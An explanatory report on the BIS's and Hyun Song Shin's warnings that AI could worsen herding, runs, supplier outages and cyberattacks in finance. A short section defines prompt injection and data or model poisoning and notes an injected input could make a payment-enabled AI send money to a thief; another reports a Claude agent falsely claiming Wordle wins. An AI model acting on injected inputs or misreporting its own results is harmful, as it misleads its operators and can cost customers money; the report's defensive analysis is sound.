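# Hyun Song Shin and the BIS on AI Risks to Financial Stability

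## What did Hyun Song Shin and the BIS warn about in 2024?

In June 2024 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves the world's central banks, published a chapter on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for them. Most of the chapter is about benefits, but a short passage concerns financial stability, the ability of the financial system to keep making payments, lending and absorbing losses under stress. The passage warned that banks and investors who rely on the same few AI models may all act alike and so deepen a market panic. The economist Hyun Song Shin, who then led the BIS's research, repeated the warning in a speech five days later and also warned about cyberattacks.

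The BIS is based in Basel, Switzerland, and more than 60 central banks own it. It takes deposits from central banks, collects statistics on international banking, publishes research, and hosts committees such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum standards for bank capital. The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and recommend remedies, which its members are not legally required to adopt. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments and reviews its members' economies and financial systems. None of these bodies can order a commercial bank to change how it uses AI, so their warnings take effect only if national authorities act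 on them.

Shin worked on the theory of financial crises before he turned to AI. He taught at Princeton before joining the BIS in 2014, and was known for his work with Stephen Morris on speculative attacks against currencies and with Tobias Adrian on how financial firms borrow more in booms and less in slumps. He was the BIS's Economic Adviser and Head of Research when the chapter appeared. He became Governor of the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, on 21 April 2026 and set out his priorities for the next four years that day in his *Inaugural address* (Shin, 2026).

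### A favourable chapter with a short warning

*Artificial intelligence and the economy* is Chapter III of the BIS's Annual Economic Report 2024. The BIS released the chapter on 25 June 2024, ahead of the full report. It explains why AI matters to central banks: AI will change the economies and financial systems they look after, and they will use it themselves. The chapter first describes how language models work, then covers the uses of AI in finance and central banking, followed by productivity, jobs and inflation. It ends with a plan for central banks to share data, models and expertise.

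The chapter's tone towards AI is warm. The BIS cited surveys in which around 70% of financial firms used AI for tasks such as predicting cash flows, tuning credit scores and catching fraud. It described Project Aurora, an experiment in which machine learning models found more money launderers than the fixed rules most countries use, and more still when banks and countries pooled their data. It also reported that programmers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, wrote 55% more lines of code with an AI assistant, although only junior staff gained. The argument in most of the chapter's 26 pages relies on this evidence, some of which is weaker than it looks because Aurora's launderers were simulated and lines of code are a crude measure of output.

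The BIS's press release, *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), emphasises the benefits of AI even more. Its first bullet point is a call for central banks to embrace AI, while herding, runs and fire sales appear in only one sentence, alongside new types of cyberattack. Shin's quotation covers only benefits, namely faster and richer information and a better chance of spotting hidden risks.

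About two pages of the chapter cover risks to finance, mostly cyberattacks, discrimination, privacy and reliance on a few AI suppliers. One five-sentence paragraph covers financial stability in the narrower sense. There the BIS pointed to market participants' dependence on the same handful of algorithms, which can act without human intervention and far faster than people can. It wrote that firms using the same algorithms could worsen herding, liquidity hoarding, runs and fire sales, and thereby increase procyclicality.

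Herding happens when many firms or investors make the same trade or decision at the same time. In a run, depositors or lenders rush to withdraw their money before others do. Liquidity hoarding means keeping cash instead of lending it, for fear of needing it. A fire sale is a forced, rapid sale of assets that pushes down their price. Procyclicality is behaviour that amplifies upswings and downturns, such as lending more in booms and selling in slumps.

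All of these are much older than AI, and they do the most damage where leverage is high. Leverage is assets divided by equity, and equity is assets minus debt. A fund with $100 of assets and $95 of debt has $5 of equity and leverage of 20. If its assets lose 1% of their value, its equity drops to $4 and its leverage rises to almost 25, even without new borrowing. The BIS's five sentences don't mention leverage, and that omission matters for what Shin argued later.

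The paragraph also covers algorithms that collude without being trained to, and new financial products that few people understand. The supporting endnote cites general policy papers, research on pricing algorithms (including one study of German petrol stations) and only one study of financial markets, on traders who choose between forecasting models. In 2024 the BIS had a plausible mechanism but very little data from finance, so it used "could" and "may" throughout.

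### Which risks fall where

A table in the chapter sorts opportunities and risks by area of finance. Stripped to the entries specific to each area, it looks like this:

| Area | Opportunities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Liquidity management, checks on customers and money laundering | Liquidity crises, sophisticated fraud and cyberattacks |
| Lending | Credit risk analysis, wider access to credit | Algorithmic discrimination, privacy concerns |
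| Insurance | Risk assessment, pricing, claims processing | Algorithmic discrimination, privacy concerns |
| Asset management | Portfolio allocation, algorithmic trading, automated advice | A zero-sum arms race for private gains, herding, algorithmic coordination |

Lending and insurance appear to share one entry, since the original table has three risk entries for four columns. This reading fits the chapter's text, which discusses unfair exclusion from credit and insurance together.

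Other risks apply to all four areas, including third-party dependency (a financial firm's reliance on outside suppliers such as cloud companies and AI developers) and model opacity (the difficulty of explaining why an AI model gave a particular output). A separate row for financial stability lists herding again, along with procyclicality and interconnected networks, a single point of failure, spillovers from the rest of the economy, and wrong decisions based on short, unrepresentative data samples.

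The table lists a liquidity crisis in payments and an arms race in asset management, but the chapter doesn't explain how AI would cause the first or what the second consists of. It does explain the entry on short samples, in a later passage on regulation. Financial crises are rare and each one is different, so a model that learns from data has few examples. Artificial data would probably not help, because generating them requires knowing the process that produces the events, and nobody knows that for crises. The BIS made this point about regulators' models, but it applies equally to banks' models.

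### What the BIS thought AI could do

The BIS also wrote in the chapter that, at least in the near term, AI could handle tasks of moderate difficulty but was "not yet able to perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment". Its main evidence came from *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, in which Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a well-known logic puzzle called Cheryl's birthday.

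Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday, tells Albert the month and Bernard the day, and leaves them to work out the rest from each other's remarks. Albert says that he doesn't know the date but is sure that Bernard doesn't either. Only the 18th and the 19th appear once in the list, so Bernard would know the date if Cheryl had told him either number. Albert's certainty therefore rules out June and May, the months in which those two days fall. Two more remarks of the same kind eliminate every date except 16 July. A solver has to reason about what other people know and what they would have said if things had been different.

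GPT-4 solved the original puzzle in all three runs. Perez-Cruz and Shin then changed the names and months but kept the structure. Two runs ended in a wrong date, and one reached the right date without valid reasoning. In the failed runs, GPT-4's working still referred to May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. The result is striking, but it rests on six runs of one model. In the *Online annex for "Testing the cognitive limits of large language models"*, Perez-Cruz and Shin added that they had not explored how far step-by-step prompting could improve the answers. They regarded such prompting as beside the point of the experiment, but it matters for judging what AI can do in practice.

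A year later, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) found a different weakness. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, they had a version of Anthropic's Claude that can operate a computer play the word game Wordle 63 times. It won 17 games and wrongly reported victory in two-thirds of all 63, because it misread colours on the screen and failed to notice its mistakes. OpenAI's o1 model solved the puzzles easily when it received accurate feedback on each guess.

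As of late 2026, the judgement on logical reasoning is out of date. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and it often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It still often falls short of experts on open-ended work that calls for judgement. The stability warning still applies because it rests on many firms handing fast decisions to similar systems, not on AI reasoning badly, and more capable systems give firms more reason to hand over those decisions.

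### What Shin said himself

Shin's speech of 30 June 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the economy* (Shin, 2024), has almost the same title as the chapter and covers the same topics in the same order in nine pages: how language models work, what central banks can do with them, jobs and inflation, and a call for cooperation. Shin spent most of the speech on uses, including nowcasting (estimating current economic conditions from up-to-the-minute data) and detecting money laundering. He cautioned central banks against "magical thinking", the belief that the tools would work wonders without plentiful and timely data.

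He warned of two dangers. The first was to financial stability, where he repeated the chapter's sentence about a handful of algorithms nearly word for word and added that AI could also help supervisors build early warning indicators. The second was cyberattacks, including better phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or running harmful software) and new attacks that make a language model misbehave or reveal sensitive information. He said defenders can also use AI to analyse threats and monitor networks, and cited a January 2024 BIS survey in which most of 32 central bank cyber experts rated AI as effective or moderately effective against attacks. The survey recorded the experts' opinions and did not test any tools.

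The pairing makes the dangers sound more manageable than they are, at least for stability. An AI system that blocks an intrusion stops the attack, but an early warning indicator only shows a supervisor that pressure is building, and someone must still act before firms start to sell. In the chapter, the BIS noted that the scarcity of data on crises limits what such models can do without human judgment. Shin left that caveat out of his speech, along with third-party dependency, discrimination, collusion and the speed at which algorithms act.

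The 2024 warning belongs only partly to Shin. The chapter is an institutional text with no personal byline. He ran the department behind the BIS's research, and the endnotes cite several papers he co-wrote, on the logic puzzle, cross-border payments and mapping economists' ideas with language models. But he is not a listed author of the works cited to support the stability paragraph, or of the working paper the BIS drew on for its table of risks. The warning about herding is therefore the BIS's, and Shin adopted it by repeating it on stage. He chose which two risks to present, each with its remedy, but he did so in his official role, as the BIS classes his address as a "BIS management speech". His papers with Perez-Cruz have a different status. The puzzle study carries a notice that its views are its authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS.

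Shin gave a keynote at a conference on AI, finance and central banking in Seoul on 17 December 2024, but nothing on record suggests that he said more there about the risks to financial stability. The keynote's title was nearly the same as the June speech's. Asia Business Daily's *Shin Hyun-song, BIS Director* reports that he talked about data, central banks' own uses of AI and the need to cooperate, and the newspaper's second article, *Lee Chang-yong, BOK Governor, Reveals at AI Conference*, describes the same themes. Neither article includes any remark by him on herding, runs or cyberattacks. The BIS's conference programme (2024) lists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics as the speaker on "AI and financial stability", and Shin's only other appearance is on the closing policy panel.

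In his inaugural address at the Bank of Korea, Shin discussed AI's effects on growth, productivity and labour markets but did not present it as a threat to financial stability. His remarks on financial stability dealt with non-bank lenders and tighter links between markets.

That changed on 17 October 2026, when he argued at a seminar in Bangkok that in leveraged markets everyone presses the sell button at the same moment, even if they use different AI models, according to the Korean business newspaper Edaily (이데일리, *AI 100개가 달라붙어도 매도 버튼은 동시에 누른다…신현송 총재의 경고*, 2026). He also expected limits on capital and leverage to matter more in the age of AI, the Korean news site Newsway reported (서, *신현송 한은 총재 "결제는 중앙은행 화폐로"...계좌 없는 원화 해외결제 추진*, 2026). By then he was speaking as a central bank governor and no longer for the BIS. Its present head, Pablo Hernández de Cos, raised his own concerns in a speech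 in Mumbai that September, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026). The scale of spending on AI infrastructure is prominent in Reuters' account of the speech, *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026).

Shin's Bangkok argument differs in substance from the 2024 text. In the chapter and his own speech, the danger came from firms using the same algorithms, which suggests that a wider variety of models would reduce it. If leverage alone can make different models sell at the same time, variety offers much less protection.

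## Could shared AI models cause herding and faster runs?

Shared models could make financial firms sell at the same time, but the damage depends at least as much on the firms' debt. The BIS's 2024 argument is only a few sentences long and omits most of the steps by which a popular algorithm could cause a market panic.

### From the same model to the same trade

The argument starts with the small number of companies that supply the leading AI models. Many banks and funds therefore end up using the same models or closely related ones, and they feed them similar data. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) note that vendors such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global sell standardised data to many institutions, and that regulation adds common data requirements. Danielsson and Uthemann call the result a "risk monoculture", in which firms that look different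 on paper share one view of what is risky.

The next step is what the BIS called "automaticity", meaning decisions without human intervention, which finance has only partly adopted. *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson's (2025) slides for a banking supervision conference, described much of the sector as still using AI to assist people who make every decision, but moving towards systems that act under human supervision. Danielsson doubts promises to keep a human in the loop because he expects firms to break them once the savings are large enough. Human approval is also a limited safeguard against herding, since risk managers who approve the same recommendation at the same time still make the same trades.

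Machines also act so quickly that banks making similar decisions sell at the same time. When committees decide, one bank may take an hour and another a week, so buyers have time to appear between the sales.

The four behaviours in the BIS's warning can lead to one another. Suppose a widely used model marks down corporate bonds. Firms sell them together, which is herding. Falling prices raise every bank's forecast of the cash it will need, so banks hoard liquidity and stop lending to each other. Some borrowers run short, and their remaining lenders rush to withdraw, which is a run. Those borrowers then have to sell their assets at whatever price they can get. This fire sale lowers prices again, and the lower prices feed back into all the models as new data.

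Herding can happen without AI. In 1987 many American funds used portfolio insurance, a rule for selling as prices fell, and Danielsson says it contributed to the crash of 19 October that year. AI could spread herding across more activities, since a general-purpose model can cover lending, trading and cash management at once.

The BIS based its warning that algorithms could collude without being taught to partly on an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020). In the experiment, pricing programs that learn by trial and error arrived at collusive prices using only price data that all of them could observe. Such a program can learn that undercutting a rival brings retaliation and that high prices earn more. The equivalent in a financial market would be dealers' algorithms keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. That costs investors money in ordinary times but doesn't threaten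 stability. Algorithms would threaten stability if they learned to abandon a market together, which Danielsson and Uthemann consider possible.

### An illustration with ten banks

Suppose ten banks each hold assets of 100 and equity of 10, for leverage of 10. They all use the same risk model, which cuts its leverage target from 10 to 9 after some bad news. Each bank can now hold assets of only 90, so it sells 10 and uses the money to repay debt. Together, the banks sell 100.

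Suppose sales of 100 push prices down by 1%. Each bank loses 0.9 on its remaining assets, and its equity drops to 9.1. At leverage of 9 it can hold 81.9, but its assets are worth 89.1, so it must sell another 7.2. Together the ten banks must sell another 72, without any further bad news. In general, a bank that keeps its leverage at L must sell (L − 1) times its loss, which here is 8 × 0.9.

If the banks instead use varied models and only two of them react to the news, those two sell 20 in total and prices fall by 0.2%. Each of the two then loses 0.18 and sells 1.44 more. Each of the other eight, whose target is still 10, loses 0.2 and sells 1.8. These second-round sales come to about 17, which brings the total to about 37, compared with 172 when the banks shared a model.

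But all ten banks sell in the second round, including eight whose models detected no problem with the assets. They sell because prices fell and they had borrowed.

The arithmetic exaggerates the effect of the sales by leaving out bargain hunters and by assuming that banks return to their targets at once, when real banks usually have some slack. It also understates the effect by stopping after two rounds and assuming that each sale moves prices equally, when buyers tend to withdraw in a panic.

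### Shin's earlier theory of crises

Shin had studied every part of this argument long before generative AI. The BIS chapter cites none of the three works below, so their connection to its warning is an inference.

The selling in the example resembles what Tobias Adrian and Shin (2010) found in American investment banks. When asset prices rise, the leverage of a household that does nothing falls, because its equity grows while its debt stays the same. The investment banks instead borrowed more as their assets grew and cut back as those assets shrank, so their leverage was procyclical.

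Danielsson and Shin (2003) wrote about "endogenous risk", the danger that people in a market create through their own reactions. They compared it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the sway, which made it worse, which made them adjust again. They didn't need to copy each other, because they were all reacting to the same movement. In a leveraged market, firms react to price moves in a similar way, and their reactions make the moves larger, even if the firms use different models.

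The third work is Stephen Morris and Shin's 1998 model of attacks on a currency. Selling the currency pays only if enough other speculators sell too. If everyone knows exactly how strong the government's position is, then over a wide range of strengths an attack can either happen or not, depending on what speculators expect each other to do. Morris and Shin showed that small differences in what each speculator knows can remove this ambiguity, leaving a single threshold of strength below which speculators attack. Later work on AI builds on this result.

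### The Danielsson–Uthemann model

Danielsson and Uthemann adapted the 1998 approach to a market that contains both people and AI systems. Each investor chooses whether to run or stay. A number θ measures the resilience of the financial system, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ. An investor who runs receives 0, while one who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing a position, and receives b if there is no crisis. Nobody observes θ exactly, but each investor has a private estimate of it, and there may also be a public signal.

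When investors have only private estimates, the crisis threshold is θ* = c/b, where c is the cost of staying and b is what staying brings in if there is no crisis. An investor exactly at the threshold thinks the share of others who will run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That investor therefore puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ*, so staying breaks even when b × θ* = c. If c is 1 and b is 2, the system fails whenever its resilience is below 0.5.

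One of the three ways AI enters the model is by making investors' private estimates more precise. The threshold stays the same, but fewer investors run needlessly when the system is sound, and nearly all investors run when it isn't.

Common information can remove the single threshold. If the public signal is precise enough relative to the private estimates, investors facing the same conditions may all stay or all run, depending on what they expect of each other. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems make this more likely because they share data, methods and designs.

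Speed raises the threshold. In the model, people who try to run get out only with probability p, while AI systems always succeed. If μ is the share of AI investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

If c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, again only as an illustration, an all-human market fails when resilience is below 0.30, a half-AI market below 0.40 and an all-AI market below 0.50. Replacing slow investors with fast ones makes the system more fragile, even if nobody's preferences or information change.

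Danielsson and Uthemann conclude from the model and a wider discussion of markets that AI will probably smooth everyday price movements but make extreme ones worse. They expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

The model makes a persuasive case that AI would speed up runs, but it can't show by how much. Its equations don't include time, so the forecast of minutes or hours comes from elsewhere. They also leave out balance sheets and asset prices, although Danielsson and Uthemann name leverage as one of the old weaknesses that AI amplifies. Two of the effects work in opposite directions, because better private information helps preserve the single threshold that common information destroys. The outcome depends on whether AI mostly improves private or common information, which is an empirical question.

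### Laboratory agents and real portfolios

At first sight, the most direct experiments so far are evidence against the BIS's fear of herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding in investment decisions, with large language models as the participants. Such studies typically give each participant a private clue about an asset's value and show the trades that others have already made. Participants herd when they ignore their own clue and copy those trades. The AI agents made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on their private information. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI-powered advice could lead to fewer asset price bubbles.

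Hansen and Lee could still lead the agents to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. Following others can be the right choice. Suppose each clue is correct 70% of the time, and two investors have bought because their clues pointed to buying. A third investor's clue points to selling. Two clues against one still leave a 70% chance that the asset is worth buying, so if the price hasn't moved, a profit-maximiser buys. Every later investor faces the same calculation and buys too, and their trades carry no new information. Trading firms want their systems to make money, so this variation may be closer to commercial use than the ones in which the agents acted independently.

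A bigger gap between these experiments and the BIS's argument is that Hansen and Lee tested whether agents imitate others, while the BIS was worried about firms that run the same algorithm. Those firms can trade the same way without watching each other. Relying on private information makes traders act differently only if their information differs. Ten copies of one model with one data feed would show no imitation in a test and still sell at the same time. Hansen and Lee also found that the agents had inherited some human biases, which could be another reason they make the same mistakes.

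Evidence from real portfolios is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) combined a theoretical model with the quarterly reports that large investment managers file with the US securities regulator, covering 99.5 million holdings and 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. They calculated that AI makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. This range comes from a multiplier, 1/(1 − r), with r put between 0.15 and 0.35. In their model, r rises with AI's share of the market (which they put at about 0.70), the similarity of AI systems' signals (about 0.60), and the degree to which AI predictions feed back into the values they forecast (about 0.28).

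Those percentages come from a model, and nobody has observed such losses. The estimate of AI's market share is especially shaky because it is inferred from the growing similarity of managers' holdings, which AI use is supposed to explain. Meng and Chen try to avoid this circularity with a statistical proxy for adoption, based partly on how receptive managers were to technology beforehand, but the 0.70 still depends on holdings becoming more similar. The theory also seems inconsistent about market depth. Each trade moves prices less as AI spreads, which normally means a deeper market, yet Meng and Chen describe this as an erosion of depth.

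One of Meng and Chen's tests bears directly on Shin's later emphasis on borrowing. They reason that if leverage drives sell-offs, returns within a group of investors should spread out under stress, because firms shed debt at different speeds. Among managers they classed as AI users, the spread under stress was 1.08 times its calm level, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Among the others, it was 1.41 times. They take this as support for shared signals over leverage as the explanation. But they concede that quarterly data and a small number of crises limit the test, and the filings don't show how much a manager has borrowed.

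They also cite 5 August 2024 as a case of algorithms magnifying a small shock. Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4% that day after a modest change in interest rates. Leverage explains the fall at least as well, because many investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets and had to unwind those bets when the yen rose.

### Why common behaviour may be hard to see

The BIS connected model opacity mainly to legal risk. A bank that can't explain its model's decisions will struggle to respond when customers complain of discrimination or misuse of their data. Extending this point to financial stability requires a small inference. Two banks may buy tools from different vendors without realising that both tools rest on the same model. Each tool can pass its bank's review. The tools' shared reaction appears only under conditions that neither bank has experienced, and nobody can reliably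 find it in advance by inspecting how the models work.

Danielsson considers black-box AI inevitable and regards explanations after the event as partial and often misleading. He wants supervisors to record which models firms use and for what, and to watch for similar movements in liquidity or risk across firms. This seems a better use of their time than seeking explanations. A supervisor can give ten banks' systems the same hypothetical shock and compare the responses without knowing how the systems produced them. Danielsson and Uthemann propose direct links between supervisors' AI and banks' AI for this purpose. They compare the idea to a Bank of England exercise that tested how firms across the financial system would respond to a market shock, but expect the links to be faster and to allow more rounds. However, the systems may respond differently in an exercise than when real money is at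 stake.

### Early warnings and limits on borrowing

The BIS hopes for early warning tools, but there are few crises to train them on. Danielsson puts the rate at one in 43 years. Even a long record wouldn't show how banks and governments will react to the next crisis, which nobody knows until it arrives. He concludes that AI has the least information to draw on in a crisis, when people need it most.

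The BIS made a more modest and more convincing case. Machine learning is best at finding patterns across many firms at once, so it is better suited to identifying which firms have borrowed heavily to hold the same assets than to predicting when they will sell. Publishing the results would also be risky. In the Danielsson–Uthemann model, an accurate public signal is what allows investors to coordinate a run, and an official warning indicator would be such a signal.

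Once selling starts, supervisors would have little time to respond. Trading halts have contained earlier crashes involving algorithms, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that halts would restrain AI systems that can anticipate them. They suggest that central banks commit in advance to emergency lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so that strategies that profit only after a deeper fall would lose their appeal. Danielsson warns that a badly designed trigger would encourage firms to game it and take more risk.

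Shin himself would rely on older tools, the limits on capital and leverage that Newsway reported. He made the case in Bangkok in October 2026, on a panel at the annual banking seminar of the Group of Thirty, a body of senior central bankers, financiers and academics. Edaily quoted him as calling the simultaneous selling a "synchronisation". The remark was a small part of his appearance, and another Korean newspaper, Herald Business, reported mainly on his plan from the same panel for international payments in won and did not mention AI.

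The example of the ten banks shows how he could be right. Suppose each bank uses a different model, their target leverage is still 10, and prices fall by 1% for some outside reason. Each bank loses 1 and must sell 9 to return to its target, so together they sell 90, regardless of how their models value the assets. With target leverage of 5, they would sell only 40 after the same fall in prices.

Such limits need careful design, because a cap that starts to bind in a slump forces the sales it is meant to prevent. They work best when they hold borrowing down in good years and leave banks some room in bad ones. Their coverage also matters, because bank capital rules don't apply directly to hedge funds, which do much of the leveraged trading. The limits would do little about collusion, which can be profitable without borrowed money.

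## How could supplier failures and AI-assisted attacks disrupt finance?

The failure of a shared supplier can stop many banks from operating at the same time. Unlike herding, this can happen even if the banks' models would never make the same trade. The BIS treated such failures and cyberattacks as related risks because an attack on one supplier can harm all the firms that rely on it.

### Why a few suppliers dominate

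The BIS attributed the small number of leading AI suppliers to what it called "data gravity". An AI developer must spend heavily on data storage, staff, cleaning data and refining algorithms before it can sell anything. After that, each extra unit of data costs almost nothing. A company with plenty of data can build a better tool, which attracts more users, whose activity produces more data for the next version.

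Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on a model for banks. The fixed cost per customer is $10 million for a developer with 100 customers and $100 million for one with ten. The larger developer can charge much less and still make a profit. Its model also gets about ten times as much use, which could give it more training data. For finance, the cost advantage is more convincing than the data advantage, because banks have strong reasons to forbid suppliers from training models on their confidential data, so extra bank customers may add little.

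The chapter's passage on this risk covers companies that provide AI models but doesn't mention cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet. AI developers depend on cloud companies too, and the cloud market is also concentrated. Retail Banker International's *AWS outage industry reaction* puts Amazon Web Services (AWS) at up to 30% of the world market, Microsoft at about 20% and Google at 13%.

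### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A fault that began in a group of AWS data centres in Northern Virginia on 20 October 2025 showed how one supplier's problem can reach many financial firms. According to TechInformed's *Major AWS outage in US-EAST-1 disrupts Canva, Lloyds Bank, Coinbase*, AWS traced the fault to the connection point for DynamoDB, a database service that many other programs use. Payment Expert's *Live AWS outage what we know so far* (2025) records that Amazon's first repair was to DNS, the internet's address book. Programs that couldn't reach the database stopped working properly, as did other AWS services in the region. Banking apps and websites that relied on those services then failed.

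In Britain, Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland lost online services for several hours, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. All three are brands of one firm, Lloyds Banking Group. Financial Institutions News reports that the outage also restricted access to the London Stock Exchange Group's data services. In Australia, customers of the bank ANZ had trouble on and off for much of the day.

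The American evidence varies in quality. Navy Federal Credit Union confirmed that several of its services had failed, but for the banks Truist and Ally, American Banker's *Navy Federal, Truist, Chime among victims of AWS outage* cites only a rise in complaints on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports. The crypto exchange Coinbase, the broker Robinhood, the payment app Venmo and the companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity reported disruptions themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025).

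The outage is relevant to the BIS's warning because a bank may think of its cloud company and its AI developer as separate suppliers, but both can fail at the same time. A bank that relies on an AI model to screen payments for fraud must then either hold payments back or let them through unchecked.

The outage didn't set off a run or a fire sale, and most services recovered within a day. Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee letter to bank and building society CEOs* (2025) summarises the Bank of England's view that an outage at one firm doesn't necessarily threaten financial stability, but a failure at a systemically important firm or at several firms at once could. A longer outage could threaten stability by disrupting payments. Banks use the money they receive during the day to make their own payments, so if several large banks can't send money, the others run short and start to hold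 on to their cash.

### Would banks be safer on their own?

Banks' own systems also fail. In early 2025, IT problems at British banks including Barclays and HSBC disrupted payments and everyday banking for hundreds of thousands of customers. Retail Banker International attributed the problems to strain on old infrastructure. Large cloud companies can afford security specialists and spare data centres that a small bank can't, so moving to the cloud may make each bank more reliable. But it may also make the banking system more fragile, because many banks would depend on the same few companies.

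Moving to a shared cloud can reduce each bank's downtime but increase the time that banks are down together. Suppose each bank's own system is down for ten hours a year, at random times, and a shared cloud is down for five. Every bank that moves to the cloud halves its downtime. But two banks with separate systems would be down at the same time for only about 41 seconds a year on average, while on the shared cloud they would be down together for all five hours, along with every other customer. In practice, cloud customers can reduce this overlap by spreading their systems over several regions, but that costs money, and some services depend on one region in ways their users don't notice.

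Open-weight models can make banks less dependent on AI developers. The developers publish the trained parameters, so a bank can run its own copy and keep using it if the developer's service fails or closes. Open-weight models also give banks a wider choice of models. However, a bank that runs its copy on rented servers still depends on the cloud company. Banks that choose the same popular open model also share its flaws, and nobody can recall every copy to fix them.

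A supplier may also have to withdraw a service that works well. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, gives an example in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to its strongest cyber model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. By July 2026 it had suspended that access, citing US export controls. All but one of the leading AI developers that EU financial firms use are headquartered outside the EU, so European banks have little say in such decisions.

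Regulators have started with cloud providers. In November 2025 the EU named 19 technology companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to its financial sector, which allows EU regulators to supervise them directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). A similar British law took effect in January 2025, but Britain hadn't named any companies when AWS had an outage that October, and members of parliament pressed the Treasury to explain the delay.

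The Treasury eventually named AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the three regulators involved, announced in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that oversight would begin on 13 July 2026. The Treasury had found that two-thirds of British firms relied on these four companies, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the British list, although the 2024 chapter was about companies like them. The ESRB also points out that the EU's register of suppliers may miss those further down the chain, such as volunteers who maintain free software used in a vendor's product.

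### Two kinds of cyberattack

The BIS separated familiar attacks that AI makes easier from attacks on AI models. In the first group, generative AI helps criminals write convincing phishing emails and malware, software that steals information or locks a company's files until the company pays a ransom. AI can also imitate a person's writing style, voice or face. A fraudster could copy a finance director's voice to persuade an employee to send money or reveal a password.

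The second group exists only because firms use AI:

- **Prompt injection** means giving a model an input designed to make it behave in a way its operator didn't intend.
- **Data poisoning** means tampering with the data from which a model learns, for example so that a filter stops recognising phishing emails.
- **Model poisoning** means interfering with the training process itself to change how the model behaves.

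These attacks matter more as banks give AI systems more authority. A malicious input may cause a chatbot to say something embarrassing or reveal a customer's data, but it could cause a system with permission to make payments to send money to a thief. Poisoning also makes relying on shared suppliers riskier, because many banks could be using the same corrupted model before anyone noticed.

The evidence on AI-enabled fraud is much weaker than the warnings about it. *A Mythos moment* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by BIS staff, reports that confirmed data breaches worldwide jumped in 2025. It cautions that the data contain little information about the tools involved, since attackers don't report what they used. In the same data, a growing share of breaches involved no human element, such as an employee falling for a trick. That doesn't fit well with the chapter's suggestion that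 AI could cause a dramatic rise in phishing. Phishing may still have grown in absolute terms, but other kinds of breach appear to have grown faster.

### What central banks' security chiefs believed

When Shin offered the reassurance in 2024 that defenders could use AI too, he relied on a January 2024 survey described in *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). The 32 respondents belonged to the Global Cyber Resilience Group, a forum for central banks' heads of information security. In one question, they rated how effective AI was at identifying and responding to cyber threats, compared with traditional methods. 44% answered "effective" or "very effective", 41% "moderately effective" and 3% "not very effective", while 13% gave no view.

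These answers are opinions, not test results, and the question's wording makes them hard to interpret. A respondent who calls AI "moderately effective" hasn't said whether it is better than traditional methods, yet Shin told his audience that central banks believed AI could outperform those methods. The question was also about "AI", while the paper treats the answers as views on generative AI. Central banks had for years used older machine learning tools for security, so some respondents may have had those in mind.

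The security chiefs saw AI as useful, but 96% rated the risk of using it in cyber security at 5 or higher on a scale of 1 to 10. Although 71% said their central bank already used generative AI, only 19% had a finished strategy for it. Their second-biggest worry about the shortage of AI specialists, after limited expertise, was dependence on outside vendors, and they expected to need the same few suppliers as everyone else.

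### What frontier AI can do for an attacker

The chapter's passage on cyber risk omits AI's ability to find unknown flaws in software, which became the main concern in 2026. In April that year, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find such flaws, work out how to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and GPT-5.5. Its first set of tests contained 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, in which a model had to break into a system through a planted flaw and retrieve a hidden token. On the expert tasks, Mythos succeeded 68.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 71.4%. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the ESRB estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, and both took over the whole network in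 some of them. Models released months earlier, at the end of 2025, had completed 34% of the steps on average.

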